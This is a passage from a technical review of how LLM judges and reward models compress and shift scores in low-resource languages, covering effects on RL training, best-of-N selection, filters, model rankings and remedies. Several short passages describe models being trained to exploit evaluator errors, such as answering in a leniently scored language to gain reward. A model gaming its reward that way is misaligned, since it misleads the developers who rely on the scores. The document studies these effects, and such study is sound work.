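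The individual scores suggest different problems at the two ends of the scale. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, but gave a 0 to only two of those that deserved a 1. It could often tell the two groups apart but gave too few 0s. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that deserved one and to 26 of those that deserved a 4. It probably couldn't tell these two groups apart, since it gave more 5s to the worse drawings. The study instead interprets this as a reluctance to use the ends of the scale, since GPT-5 was clearly able to give a 5.

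Changing the prompt helped only partly. When the researchers showed GPT-5 five scored examples at each level, the share it scored correctly rose from 22% to 52% for the best drawings, but only from 35% to 41% for the worst. They also tried removing the medical wording, in case it was making the model cautious, but the scores got worse overall, and only 5% of the best drawings got a 5.

The study suggests that models may learn to avoid extreme scores when they are trained on human ratings during alignment, but it didn't test this. In experiments by Sato and colleagues, alignment concentrated scores near 8 on a scale from 0 to 9, which is more consistent with models learning a typical score than with a general preference for the middle.

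Given these results, differences between languages have to explain only part of the compression. Suppose a judge's scores rise by 0.7 points for each point of quality in English and by 0.35 in Amharic. The judge's general tendency to compress scores explains why the English figure is below 1, so the change of language has to account only for the Amharic figure being half the English one. Compression that is equal in all languages would give the same figure in both, so it can't explain the narrowing across languages that Son and colleagues found on parallel data.

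The general and the language-specific compression may also have the same cause. If judges stay close to their usual score when they are uncertain, they will do this with hard-to-grade English essays too, and more so in Amharic because they are less certain of what the text means.

### A preference for translated text

Machine translations often have recognisable wording and sentence structure, known as translationese. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested whether judges favour it, using 200 Belebele items in each of 30 languages. For each item, they machine-translated the original text into another language and back, then asked a judge to choose between the original and the back-translated version. They kept the two texts within 5% of each other in length and counted only choices that stayed the same when the order was reversed. GPT-4o's preference for the back-translated version was weak in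 high-resource languages and much stronger in low-resource ones.

Judges tended to prefer the version whose internal representation in the model was closer to that of English text, and the version that was easier to predict from an English translation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest that models learn these preferences because their training data is mostly English and much of the rest is translated, but acknowledge that they can't trace the preferences to particular training data.

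A bonus for translationese narrows the score gap only when the bad answer is machine-translated and a person wrote the good one. Suppose the good answer deserves 4.5, the bad one deserves 1.5, and translationese adds 0.5 points. The gap falls from 3 to 2.5 if only the bad answer is translated, rises to 3.5 if only the good one is, and stays at 3 if both or neither are.

The preference should cancel out in MM-Eval's parallel subset, where the chosen and rejected responses come from the same human translations, so it is a poor explanation for the narrowing there. It may have contributed, though, to the low accuracy on MM-Eval's Safety pairs in Swahili and Basque, where only the harmful answers were machine-translated.

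A preference for translationese could also raise all the scores in a language. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the English responses are originals and the rest are translations. If judges favor translations, and do so more strongly in lower-resource languages, those languages will get higher scores. The translation method therefore matters, but Zhou and colleagues describe the translations as professional human work, while Son and colleagues say the same dataset was machine-translated. Scoring answers that native speakers wrote directly in each language would show whether the shift remains without translation.

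The size of the bonus is unknown because the judges chose between texts and didn't score them. A judge that strongly prefers one text in direct comparisons might score it only a tenth of a point higher, or no higher, when scoring each text separately.

### Predictions and evidence

The table compares the explanations. "Higher" and "lower" describe scores in a low-resource language relative to English, except in the row on general compression, where the comparison is with human scores.

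| Explanation | Good answers | Bad answers | Prediction that could refute it | Present evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Lower | Higher | Scores vary widely, and the gap is normal for texts the judge summarises correctly | Two published examples from Prometheus2, and text-specific errors in reward models |
| Pull toward the usual score | Lower, if above the usual score | Higher, if below the usual score | Scores stay close together, and changing the judge's expectations moves them more in low-resource languages | Similar behaviour in estimation tasks, but no direct test on judges |
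| Uncertainty that raises scores | Higher | Higher | The gap stays the same away from the top of the scale | Correlations across 23 languages, based only on rejected responses, with mixed results within languages |
| Compression in every language | Lower | Higher | The gap narrows equally in all languages | Found in two of four English essay sets and in clock drawings; MM-Eval's parallel data rules it out as the only cause |
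| Preference for translated text | Higher, if translated | Higher, if translated | The gap changes only when one answer is translated and the other is not | Strong preferences in direct comparisons in low-resource languages, but no measured effect on scores |

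## Effects on training rewards, filters and rankings

In the equation score = a + b × quality + error, a smaller b does not harm uses that depend only on the order of the scores, as long as the errors shrink in proportion. If b falls while the errors stay the same size, every use becomes less reliable because the errors hide more of the real differences in quality. Researchers have measured few of these effects directly, and hardly any in low-resource languages.

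### Training with a penalty for change

In reinforcement learning, a model trained only to raise its score soon finds answers that exploit the evaluator's mistakes, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a number β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities have changed. For each request, training then tries to maximise:

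average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π stands for the new model's probabilities for each answer and π_ref for the starting model's. The KL divergence is the average of log(π / π_ref), and substituting this turns the expression into a constant minus β × KL(π, π*), where π* is proportional to π_ref × exp(reward / β). A KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise, so the optimum is:

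π ∝ π_ref × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, one of which is 2 quality points better. With b = 1, β = 1 and no errors, the optimal model gives the better answer 88% of the time, a ratio of e² to 1. With b = 0.4, it does so only 69% of the time, a ratio of e^0.8 to 1.

Compressing the scores therefore has the same effect as raising the penalty β. For example, b = 0.4 with β = 1 gives the same result as b = 1 with β = 2.5. Someone training in a single language can compensate by lowering β, but a multilingual run with one β for all languages will improve the model less in the languages with compressed scores.

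Lowering β also strengthens the effect of errors. If an evaluator mistakenly scores one of two equally good answers a point higher, the optimum favours that answer by 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and by 12 to 1 at β = 0.4. This applies to errors that recur whenever the evaluator scores the same answer, as a reward model's do. Errors that vary randomly between runs slow training but don't change the optimum, which depends on each answer's average reward.

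A language shift cancels out if all the answers to a request are in the same language. But a model that can switch languages could earn a higher reward by answering in one that the evaluator scores generously. Zhou and colleagues warn of this but didn't train a model to test it. By the formula, a shift of half a point would multiply the odds of an answer in the generously scored language by 1.6 at β = 1 and by 148 at β = 0.1, unless the evaluator marks down answers in the wrong language.

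In practice, training usually stops well before the optimum, so its speed matters too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to all the answers the model being trained is likely to write. The minimum time to reach a given improvement scales with the variance of those scores to the power −1/3. With no errors, halving b cuts the variance to a quarter and raises this minimum by 59%, though the actual slowdown could be larger.

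They also tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, though not in a multilingual setting. They used a strong reward model in place of human preferences and made a version of it that ranked all answers in the same order but gave them closer scores. This version ranked every pair correctly, yet it improved the language model more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the language model's own answer pairs correctly. Across the six reward models they compared, improvement after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with score variance and −0.28 with accuracy on those pairs. Six reward models is a small sample. The advantage of the less accurate ones also may not last, because with longer training, true quality can stop rising or even fall as the language model learns to exploit their errors.

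Before training, Razin and colleagues put all the rewards on a common scale, as developers often do. This removes compression that is equal in every language, but not compression that affects only some languages, because dividing every score by the same number leaves the Amharic score gap just as small relative to the English one.

### Dividing rewards by their spread

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, adjusts the scale separately for each request. The model writes a group of answers, and GRPO converts each reward into an advantage:

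advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Rewards of 5, 5, 1 and 1 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Compressed rewards of 3.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 2.5 have the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, so they give the same advantages. If the scores contain no errors, neither compression nor a language shift changes the advantages.

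Whole-number scores are an exception. Suppose four answers deserve 4, 3, 3 and 2. Shrinking these scores toward a midpoint of 3 with b = 0.4 gives 3.4, 3, 3 and 2.6, which a judge that rounds to whole numbers will all score as 3. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) describes the same problem in groups where every answer is correct and earns the same reward.

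Near-ties can do more damage than ties. If a judge gives seven of eight answers a 3 and the other a 4, the 4 gets an advantage of +2.65 and each 3 gets −0.38. Seven 1s and a 5 give the same advantages. A chance difference of one point therefore affects training as much as a real difference of four points.

The table shows how this works with continuous scores. It assumes groups of eight answers, with a standard deviation of 1 for quality and 0.5 for the errors.

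| b | Standard deviation of rewards | Share of reward variance due to errors | Wrong sign, answer 1 point above the group mean | Wrong sign, answer 0.5 points above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 20% | 2% | 14% |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 61% | 20% | 33% |

When the sign is wrong, training makes a better-than-average answer less likely. The last two columns follow the approach of *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026), which treats a judge's errors as independent draws from a bell curve. That paper points out that most answers are close to the group mean, where the sign is wrong most often. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, the minimum random error in GRPO's updates is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

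Outside multilingual training, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving out the division by the standard deviation improved both the quality and variety of a model's answers when the reward came from a Bradley–Terry-style model. Its explanation is that the division magnifies noise when rewards are noisy and close together.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained language models to recommend items, with a reward based on how many people had named each item. In what the paper treats as a worst case, only one answer in a group contains a named item, and a single vote out of 40 could give that answer the same advantage as all 40 votes would. One run became unstable after about 850 steps, but a control on answer length let a different model train normally with the same reward.

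Some methods leave out the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that subtracting only the group mean is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to RLOO, the method in Razin and colleagues' main experiments. Leaving out the division avoids magnifying the errors, but the learning signal for a language with b = 0.4 is then only 40% as strong as for a language with b = 1. With the division, updates in the two languages are similar in size, but more of each update is noise in the language with b = 0.4.

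### What training runs have measured

No one seems to have published a training run that isolates the effect of compressed scores in a low-resource language. The closest is *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025), a study of Norwegian, which has few instruction-following datasets. The model, already trained on a large amount of Norwegian text, wrote eight answers to each request. A judge, Mistral Nemo 12B, graded them and could also see a good answer in English. The training then divided the rewards by their spread.

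Five native speakers then compared the fluency of different models. With ties counted as half a win, the trained model beat the judge's own Norwegian in 91.8% of comparisons and a model trained on machine-translated answers in 67.5%. The researchers repeated the training with other judges, eight in all, whose own fluency ranged from 39 to 84 out of 100 on an automatic measure. The resulting models all scored between 92 and 94.

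A judge that writes a language badly can therefore still be useful for training models in that language. But the judges graded overall quality, and Samuel and colleagues think the choice of judge did affect qualities other than fluency. The judges also understood Norwegian well, answering 86% to 92% of reading questions correctly, so the results may not apply to a judge that misreads the answers it grades. The study didn't measure the judges' score gaps.

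Evaluator rewards have caused actual harm in low-resource translation. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate between 101 languages, using rewards from quality-estimation models, which grade translations without a human reference translation. They found that quality-estimation models fail to detect certain kinds of bad translation, and that reinforcement learning tends to amplify these failures and produce worse translators. Their remedy includes adding checks on word alignment and language alignment to the reward. The harm came from errors that recur in the same circumstances, and a small b alone would not produce such errors.

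If a model gets worse in one language after training, the evaluator isn't necessarily at fault. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) covers nine base models and 11 training languages, with rewards based on verifiable answers instead of an evaluator's scores. Training in one language often helped in others, but average gains could hide large losses in difficult mathematics or English tasks for some combinations of model and training language.

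Researchers could test this directly on similar tasks with verifiable answers. They would train a model on the same questions in two languages, then repeat the run with smaller reward differences in one language, and again with errors added to the rewards. Any change in the results would come from the rewards.

### Picking the best of several answers

For best-of-N selection, suppose that the quality of the answers to a request follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ_q, and that the scores follow one too, with a correlation of ρ between score and quality. An answer that scores z standard deviations above average is then, on average, ρ × σ_q × z better than average. The expected gain over a random choice is therefore:

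expected gain = ρ × σ_q × expected maximum of N standard normal draws

The expected maximum of 32 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.07. Selecting the highest-scored of 32 answers therefore raises expected quality by 1.66 standard deviations if the evaluator's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with quality, and by 0.62 if the correlation is 0.3. With the better evaluator, selecting from just three answers gives a gain of 0.68, more than the weaker evaluator gives with 32.

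Compression without errors leaves the correlation at 1, so it costs nothing. With errors of standard deviation σ:

ρ = b × σ_q / √(b² × σ_q² + σ²)

If the errors stay the same size, the correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.55 when the slope b halves, and to 0.3 when b falls to about 24% of its original value.

The formula also predicts that an evaluator will achieve a fraction ρ of a perfect evaluator's gain. Measurements in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) fit this prediction, although they don't compare languages. Five judges scored four answers to each of about 500 requests, and Landesberg compared the judges' choices with the dataset's reference scores.

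| Judge | Correlation across all answers | Correlation within requests | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The share of the possible gain is close to the correlation within requests. The correlation across all answers is higher because it also reflects whether the judge gives higher scores on requests that tend to get good answers, which doesn't help it choose between answers to the same request. A correlation across several languages could be misleading for the same reason. If models write worse in Amharic than in English, a judge that gives every Amharic answer a 2 and every English answer a 4 will agree somewhat with human ratings, but it can't pick the best answer in either language.

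Ties also reduce the gain. In a larger test with 5,000 requests, GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of the pairs tied. It achieved 21% of the possible gain, compared with the 27% expected from its correlation within requests. When Landesberg had it directly compare tied answers whose reference scores differed, it chose the higher-scoring answer 78.5% of the time, so it could distinguish many answers that it had scored the same.

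The answers in these tests mostly came from different models or from the same model with different instructions. Best-of-N normally uses several answers from one model, which tend to be more alike. In a 24-request pilot that used answers from one model, the judge achieved only 2.2% of the possible gain, even though its correlation across all answers was 0.70. The sample is very small, but the result is a reason to test a judge on the kind of answers it will choose between.

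### Preference pairs labelled by a judge

Developers also use judges to create training data. The judge scores two answers to the same request, and the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen response. These pairs can train a reward model, or train a language model directly. The labels stay correct if scores are only compressed toward the middle, but scoring errors can reverse them, and whole-number scores also produce ties.

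The section on testing introduced two invented judges, A and B, with identical averages. In the low-resource language, judge A gave mostly moderate scores, while judge B often gave good answers a 1 and bad answers a 5. The table shows what happens if each judge labels pairs of one good and one bad answer.

| Rule for making pairs | Judge A, pairs kept | Judge A, wrong labels | Judge B, pairs kept | Judge B, wrong labels |
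|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break ties at random | 100% | 16% | 100% | 34% |
| Drop ties | 77% | 6% | 73% | 28% |
| Require a difference of at least 2 points | 34% | 1% | 58% | 23% |

Requiring a larger score difference almost eliminates judge A's mistakes but discards two-thirds of its pairs. If the same rule applies to every language, the dataset will contain far fewer pairs from the languages with compressed scores. For judge B, the rule discards many pairs and still leaves nearly a quarter of the labels wrong, because that judge's mistakes are large.

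Wrong labels can also compress the scores of a new reward model trained on them. Bradley–Terry training fits the difference between two scores to how often one answer wins. If a share w of the labels is wrong for a certain kind of pair, the best-fitting difference is ln((1 − w) / w). With ties dropped, this is about 2.8 for judge A's labels and 1.0 for judge B's. A reward model trained on accurate English labels and judge B's Amharic labels would therefore tend to have a smaller score gap in Amharic, even if it could read both languages perfectly.

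These figures are calculations, and judge-made preference data can still be useful in practice. *mR3* (Anugraha et al., 2025) trained an evaluator on 72 languages and reports that it worked well for preference training. That result shows an overall benefit, but not how many labels were wrong in each language.

### One threshold for every language

Differences between languages affect filters more because filters depend on the score itself. Zhou and colleagues tested this with the rejected responses from their parallel data in 23 languages. For each evaluator and type of content, they set a single threshold at the median score, then calculated the share of responses in each language that scored above it.

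Averaged over the four reward models, the difference between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates was 20 percentage points on Reasoning, 34 on Chat, 37 on Safety and 43 on Chat-Hard. Two judges were tested separately. The difference for GPT-4.1-mini was 20 points on Safety and 14 on Chat-Hard, and for Qwen3-32B it was 33 on Safety and 30 on Chat-Hard.

On Safety, one of the Skywork reward models passed 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, although its pairwise accuracy was high in both languages (93% and 87%). One request asked why free speech leads to hate speech, and the rejected response of the pair agreed with that premise. It failed in English with a score of −4.51 but passed in Ukrainian with +3.57.

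All of these responses were the worse ones in their pairs, so a higher acceptance rate means that more poor answers get through. The rates are not realistic, because a median threshold accepts half of the responses by design and a real safety filter would probably be stricter. The important result is the differences between languages, which come mainly from a language shift. Separate thresholds for each language reduce these differences but don't remove them.

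Compression matters most for how many good answers would fail, but the study didn't report this. The next table gives calculated failure rates for a good answer of quality +1 and a bad one of quality −1, assuming errors with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Language | a | b | Good answers passing at 3 | Bad answers passing at 3 | Good answers passing at 3.5 | Bad answers passing at 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
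| Reference language | 3 | 1 | 98% | 2% | 84% | under 1% |
| Higher a | 3.5 | 1 | over 99% | 16% | 98% | 2% |
| Smaller b | 3 | 0.5 | 84% | 16% | 50% | 2% |
| Higher a, smaller b | 3.5 | 0.5 | 98% | 50% | 84% | 16% |

If scores are only shifted, raising the threshold from 3 to 3.5 restores the reference language's pass rates. No threshold can restore them if scores are compressed. At a threshold of 3, compression makes more bad answers pass and more good ones fail, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. When scores are both shifted and compressed, a threshold of 3 passes half of the bad answers, while the pass rate for good ones looks normal.

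Without scoring errors, a threshold of 3 would still separate good answers, compressed to a score of 3.5, from bad ones, compressed to 2.5. But a threshold of 4, the score of a good answer in the reference language, would reject every good answer in the language with compressed scores.

The same problem affects training data. Suppose a developer keeps only answers that score at least 4. Judge A would keep 55% of the good answers and 6% of the bad ones, while judge B would keep 65% and 33%. If half the original answers were good and half bad, about 10% of the answers judge A kept would be bad, compared with about a third of those judge B kept.

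### Rankings of models

When a judge's average scores decide which of two models is better, the number of test items determines how small a difference the comparison can detect. Suppose the models really differ by d points of quality, and their scores on individual items have a standard deviation of s. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, with separate items for each model, the number of items per model is:

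n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / (b × d)²

The table gives the results for a true difference of 0.3. In the reference language, the scores' standard deviation of 1 combines a standard deviation of 0.8 in quality with one of 0.6 in errors.

| Case | b | s | Items per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference language | 1 | 1 | 174 |
| b and errors both halved | 0.5 | 0.5 | 174 |
| b halved, errors unchanged | 0.5 | 0.72 | 363 |
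| b halved, errors nearly doubled | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1,005 |

Compression alone doesn't increase the number of items needed to compare two models, because the random variation shrinks along with the difference between their scores. Most of the extra items are needed because of errors that stay the same or grow. If both models answer the same items, comparing them item by item usually reduces the number needed, but these errors still add to it.

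An average across languages can rank two models wrongly even when the judge ranks them correctly in each language. Suppose model X is better than model Y by 0.6 points in Swahili and worse by 0.4 in English. If both languages have equal weight, X leads by 0.1 on average. If the judge halves the difference in Swahili, X leads there by only 0.3 and falls 0.05 behind overall. This has the same effect on the ranking as reducing Swahili's weight from a half to a third. Testing more items would make the averages more precise, but it wouldn't fix the ranking because the judge would still halve the Swahili difference.

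The real differences between models can be much larger in a less well-supported language, which counteracts score compression. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) used GPT-5-mini to grade customer-support conversations written by six models. The models' average grammar grades ranged from 1.50 to 3.17 in Estonian but only from 3.91 to 3.99 in English. An average across the two languages would depend almost entirely on the Estonian scores, even if the judge compressed them considerably.

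That study mainly tested whether the models' ranking stays the same across Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. The models wrote conversations in each language from the same range of settings, such as the industry and the customer's problem, and the judge graded 100 conversations per model in each language. The rankings for grammar, readability and fluency were similar in all three languages, with only one to three of the 15 model pairs changing order between two languages.

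Chung and Freienthal also had the judge infer each conversation's settings from its text. The ranking of models on this task changed greatly between languages. They report that 9 of the 15 model pairs changed order between Estonian and Finnish, 6 between Estonian and Hungarian, and 7 between Finnish and Hungarian. Two unrelated rankings would differ in 7.5 pairs on average. The published averages imply only six or seven changes between Estonian and Finnish, which is still close to chance.

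They also conclude that coherence rankings are inconsistent across the three languages, with correlations near zero or below. Their own averages don't support this, because they put the six models in almost the same order in each language, with one clear reversal between any two languages.

The rankings on the settings task may be unstable for reasons other than the judge. The models wrote new conversations in each language, so a model may have followed its instructions better in one language than in another. Six judges also had nearly the same accuracy on this task in Finnish, which suggests that the difficulty lay in the conversations or the settings. The study is a good reason to check rankings separately in each language, but it doesn't show that compressed scores changed the rankings.

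Comparing one model's scores across languages is riskier than comparing two models in the same language. Suppose a model's answers have a quality of +1 in English and −1 in Amharic, and a judge's average score is a + b × quality. With a = 3 and b = 1 in both languages, the averages would be 4 and 2. If b is 0.5 in Amharic, the Amharic average rises to 2.5, and if a is also 3.5 there, it rises to 3. The gap between the languages then shrinks from 2 points to 1, so a developer could conclude that the model serves Amharic speakers much better than it does.

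## Ways to reduce the compression, and what each costs

In the equation score = a + b × quality + error, a remedy can undo a language shift (a), undo compression (b) or reduce the error. The first two take only arithmetic, but they can't help an evaluator tell two answers apart. Reducing the error can, and it usually means reading the scores differently or changing the prompt or the evaluator.

No one seems to have published a full test of any remedy. Such a test would start with a judge whose score gap is smaller in a low-resource language than in English, then check whether the remedy widens it again. The available studies mostly report acceptance rates or correlations with human scores, often in high-resource languages.

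### Comparing answers in pairs

A user who only needs to rank answers can have the judge compare two answers in the same language instead of scoring each one. Any shift in scores due to the language then cancels out, and compression alone does not change the ranking. Comparisons can also reveal differences that whole-number scores hide, as they did for the Bashkir judges and for GPT-5 in Landesberg's test.

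Pairwise comparisons can still be wrong, so a common safeguard is to show each pair in both orders and keep only the verdicts that agree. In KC's small Swahili test, this rule would have discarded about half of the pairs.

Judging errors also compress win rates. Suppose one model gives the better answer to 80% of requests. Its measured win rate will be 77% if the judge picks the better answer 95% of the time, but 59% if the judge does so 65% of the time. Comparing win rates between Amharic and English is therefore no more reliable than comparing average scores.

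Comparisons also take more judge calls. Ten answers need ten pointwise scores, but 90 comparisons if the judge sees every pair in both orders. Comparing each answer with one fixed reference answer takes only 20, but gives less information about which of two answers is better when both beat the reference. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) note in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* that pairwise verdicts can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Comparisons also can't replace pointwise scores in filtering or rubric grading, which need a score for each answer.

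### Subtracting an offset for each language

The simplest correction for a language shift is to subtract it. Zhou and colleagues estimated the shift for each reward model as its average score in a language minus its average over all 23 languages, then subtracted that shift from every score in the language. This has the same effect as keeping the original scores and setting a separate threshold for each language.

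The table gives the difference in acceptance rates between the most and least leniently scored languages, averaged over four reward models.

| Type of content | Before correction (percentage points) | After correction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 | 13.5 |
| Chat-Hard | 43.0 | 13.0 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Average | 33.4 | 11.6 |

The correction removed all the differences between the languages' average scores, but this was almost guaranteed because the researchers calculated the offsets from the same responses they corrected. It would probably work less well on new texts.

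Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining 11.6 points to differences in spread and to responses whose relative score depends on the language. Chance may also explain much of it, because each language had only about 100 responses of each type. If scores follow a bell curve, text-specific differences of the size they measured would produce a gap of roughly 10 points among 23 languages, even if the languages had equal spreads.

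An offset can make some scores less accurate if compression is also present. Suppose a good and a bad answer score 4 and 2 in English but 4 and 3 in another language. An offset calculated from bad answers alone, as in this experiment, would be 1 point. Subtracting it corrects the bad answer's score but lowers the good answer's to 3. An offset calculated from both answers would be 0.5, which leaves the good answer's score too low and the bad answer's too high.

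The texts used to calculate the offset must also be equally good in every language. If a developer uses a model's real outputs, and the model writes worse in Amharic, the offset will hide that difference. Parallel data avoids this if the translations are accurate.

### Stretching the scores

To undo compression, the scores have to move further apart. With the same good and bad answers in both languages, the correction is:

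corrected score = reference mean + (reference gap / language gap) × (score − language mean)

Judge A, the invented judge from the section on testing, gave mostly moderate scores. The gap between its average scores for good and bad answers was 3.1 in English and 1.1 in the low-resource language, so the correction multiplies each score's distance from the mean by 2.8. A score of 4 becomes 5.6, a 3 becomes 2.8 and a 2 becomes 0. After the correction, good answers average 4.5 and bad ones 1.4, as in English.

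The correction adds no information about any answer. Tied answers stay tied, and the ranking doesn't change. The standard deviation of the errors grows by the same factor as the gap, from 0.7 to about 2.0, so pairwise accuracy stays at 84%. For the more erratic judge B, the same correction restores the same averages, but a good answer that wrongly got a 1 now gets −2.8.

Stretching is therefore useful for averages, such as a benchmark score that combines several languages, but much less useful for decisions about single answers. Changing every stretched score above 5 to 5 and every score below 1 to 1 undoes part of the correction, reducing judge A's gap from 3.1 to 1.9.

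The correction can fail if it uses the wrong regression. A regression that predicts the human score from the judge's score makes the smallest errors on single answers, but it keeps scores close together when the judge is unreliable. If b is 0.5, quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, this regression has a slope of 1 and doesn't stretch the scores at all. Restoring the range requires dividing the judge's scores by b, the slope of those scores against quality.

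The correction needs native speakers to confirm the quality of texts across the whole scale, not just good ones. With 50 good and 50 bad texts, judge A's gap of 1.1 has a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.4. If the English gap is known exactly, the correction factor lies between 2.3 and 3.7. For judge B, whose errors are larger, the factor's interval is 1.8 to 7.2, which is too wide to be much use. The correction should then be tested on a separate set of texts, and a new judge, prompt or type of text requires new measurements.

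Applying an offset or a stretch also requires identifying each text's language, which automatic tools do unreliably when a text mixes languages.

### Using the probabilities behind a score

Before a judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Normally the user sees only the score it writes, but a "soft score" averages over all the possible ones:

soft score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 5 × P(5)

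Suppose a judge gives one answer a 55% chance of a 3 and a 45% chance of a 4, and gives another answer a 55% chance of a 3 and a 45% chance of a 2. The most likely score for both is 3, but their soft scores are 3.45 and 2.55. Soft scores can therefore break ties, and they don't vary randomly between runs.

Soft scores can narrow the gap between good and bad answers. If a judge assigns a good answer a 60% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of each other score, the most likely score is 5, but the soft score, which is the probability-weighted average, is 4. If it assigns a bad answer a 60% chance of a 1 and a 10% chance of each other score, the score rises from 1 to 2. The gap falls from 4 to 2, although the judge's probabilities haven't changed. Soft scores are therefore better suited to ranking answers than to restoring the range, and they need to be compared with soft scores in English.

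Girrbach and colleagues compared soft scores with whole-number scores from 1 to 10. They measured average pairwise accuracy on ten benchmarks, breaking ties at random. They also measured how well the scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's rankings of 22 answers to each request.

| Judge | Accuracy, whole numbers | Accuracy, soft scores | Rank correlation, whole numbers | Rank correlation, soft scores |
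|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 0.40 | −0.15 |

Three of these judges improved, but Qwen3 14B became much worse. The method failed completely for Prometheus 2, which didn't follow the instruction to reply with only a number. Users therefore have to test soft scores on the judge they plan to use.

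The study also tried asking judges whether an answer was good and using the probability of "yes" as the score. This was about as accurate as soft scoring for some judges, but most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so they agreed less well with human and GPT-4 grades.

The study also tested a probe, a small classifier that predicts quality from the judge's internal activations. It raised Qwen3 14B's pairwise accuracy to 78%, which suggests that the activations contain useful information that the model's score probabilities don't reflect. Training a probe requires pairs of better and worse answers, which a low-resource language may not have. The study didn't test whether a probe trained on English would work in other languages.

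*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) combines the score probabilities of six small judges. A small network, trained on human scores, sets each judge's weight separately for each text. Across ten combinations of dataset and scale, the average rank correlation with human scores was 0.383, compared with 0.304 when all six judges had equal weight and 0.341 for the best single judge. The gain over the best single judge was uncertain in that test, but it held over 16 combinations, averaging 0.039.

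Combining judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. Here the correlation between the judges' errors averaged 0.78. If the errors are equally large, averaging six such judges reduces the standard deviation of the error by only about 10%, compared with 59% for judges with unrelated errors. Combining a strong evaluator with others can even give worse results than using it alone. COMET, a specialised translation metric, correlated with human scores at 0.43 on its own, but the combination that included it correlated at only 0.16.

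Neither study reports results for a low-resource language. Soft scores should help in these languages if the judge's score probabilities partly capture differences in quality that are lost when it gives a single rounded score. They won't help if the judge misinterprets the text altogether, because the probabilities will be wrong too. Both methods also need access to the score probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

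### Changing the scale

Changing the rating scale takes almost no effort to try, but its effect is hard to predict. Liu and colleagues tested five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, in 30 combinations of judge and dataset. Each scale gave the highest correlation with human scores in at least one combination.

Sato and colleagues tried several ways to spread out clustered scores, using small models on English-to-German translation and English grammar correction. On translation, scoring from 1 to 100 instead of 0 to 9 raised Gemma's correlation with human scores from 0.08 to 0.14. On grammar correction, scoring from 1 to 5 raised Llama 3's correlation from 0.18 to 0.25 but lowered Qwen2's from 0.37 to 0.35.

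Another remedy used human scores to reweight each judge's repeated scores, so that scores it gave too often counted for less. This reduced the clustering on translation in all four models, but Mistral's correlation fell from 0.20 to 0.15. On grammar, Llama 3's correlation fell from 0.18 to 0.02. Raising the temperature also spread the scores out without reliably making them more accurate. A wider spread alone therefore doesn't show that a remedy has worked.

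Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 scales and converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 100. After conversion, 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from those given on a scale from 0 to 5. The differences were largest on some scales with unusual limits. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge gave a 7.0 more than half the time, which converts to 80 out of 100.

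Telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer reduced the problem. On one mathematics benchmark, the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points on the 6.2–7.2 scale fell from 65% to 3%. On open-ended requests, it fell only from 97% to 72%. The researchers tried this instruction only on scales with unusual limits, and they measured agreement with scores on the 0–5 scale, not with human scores.

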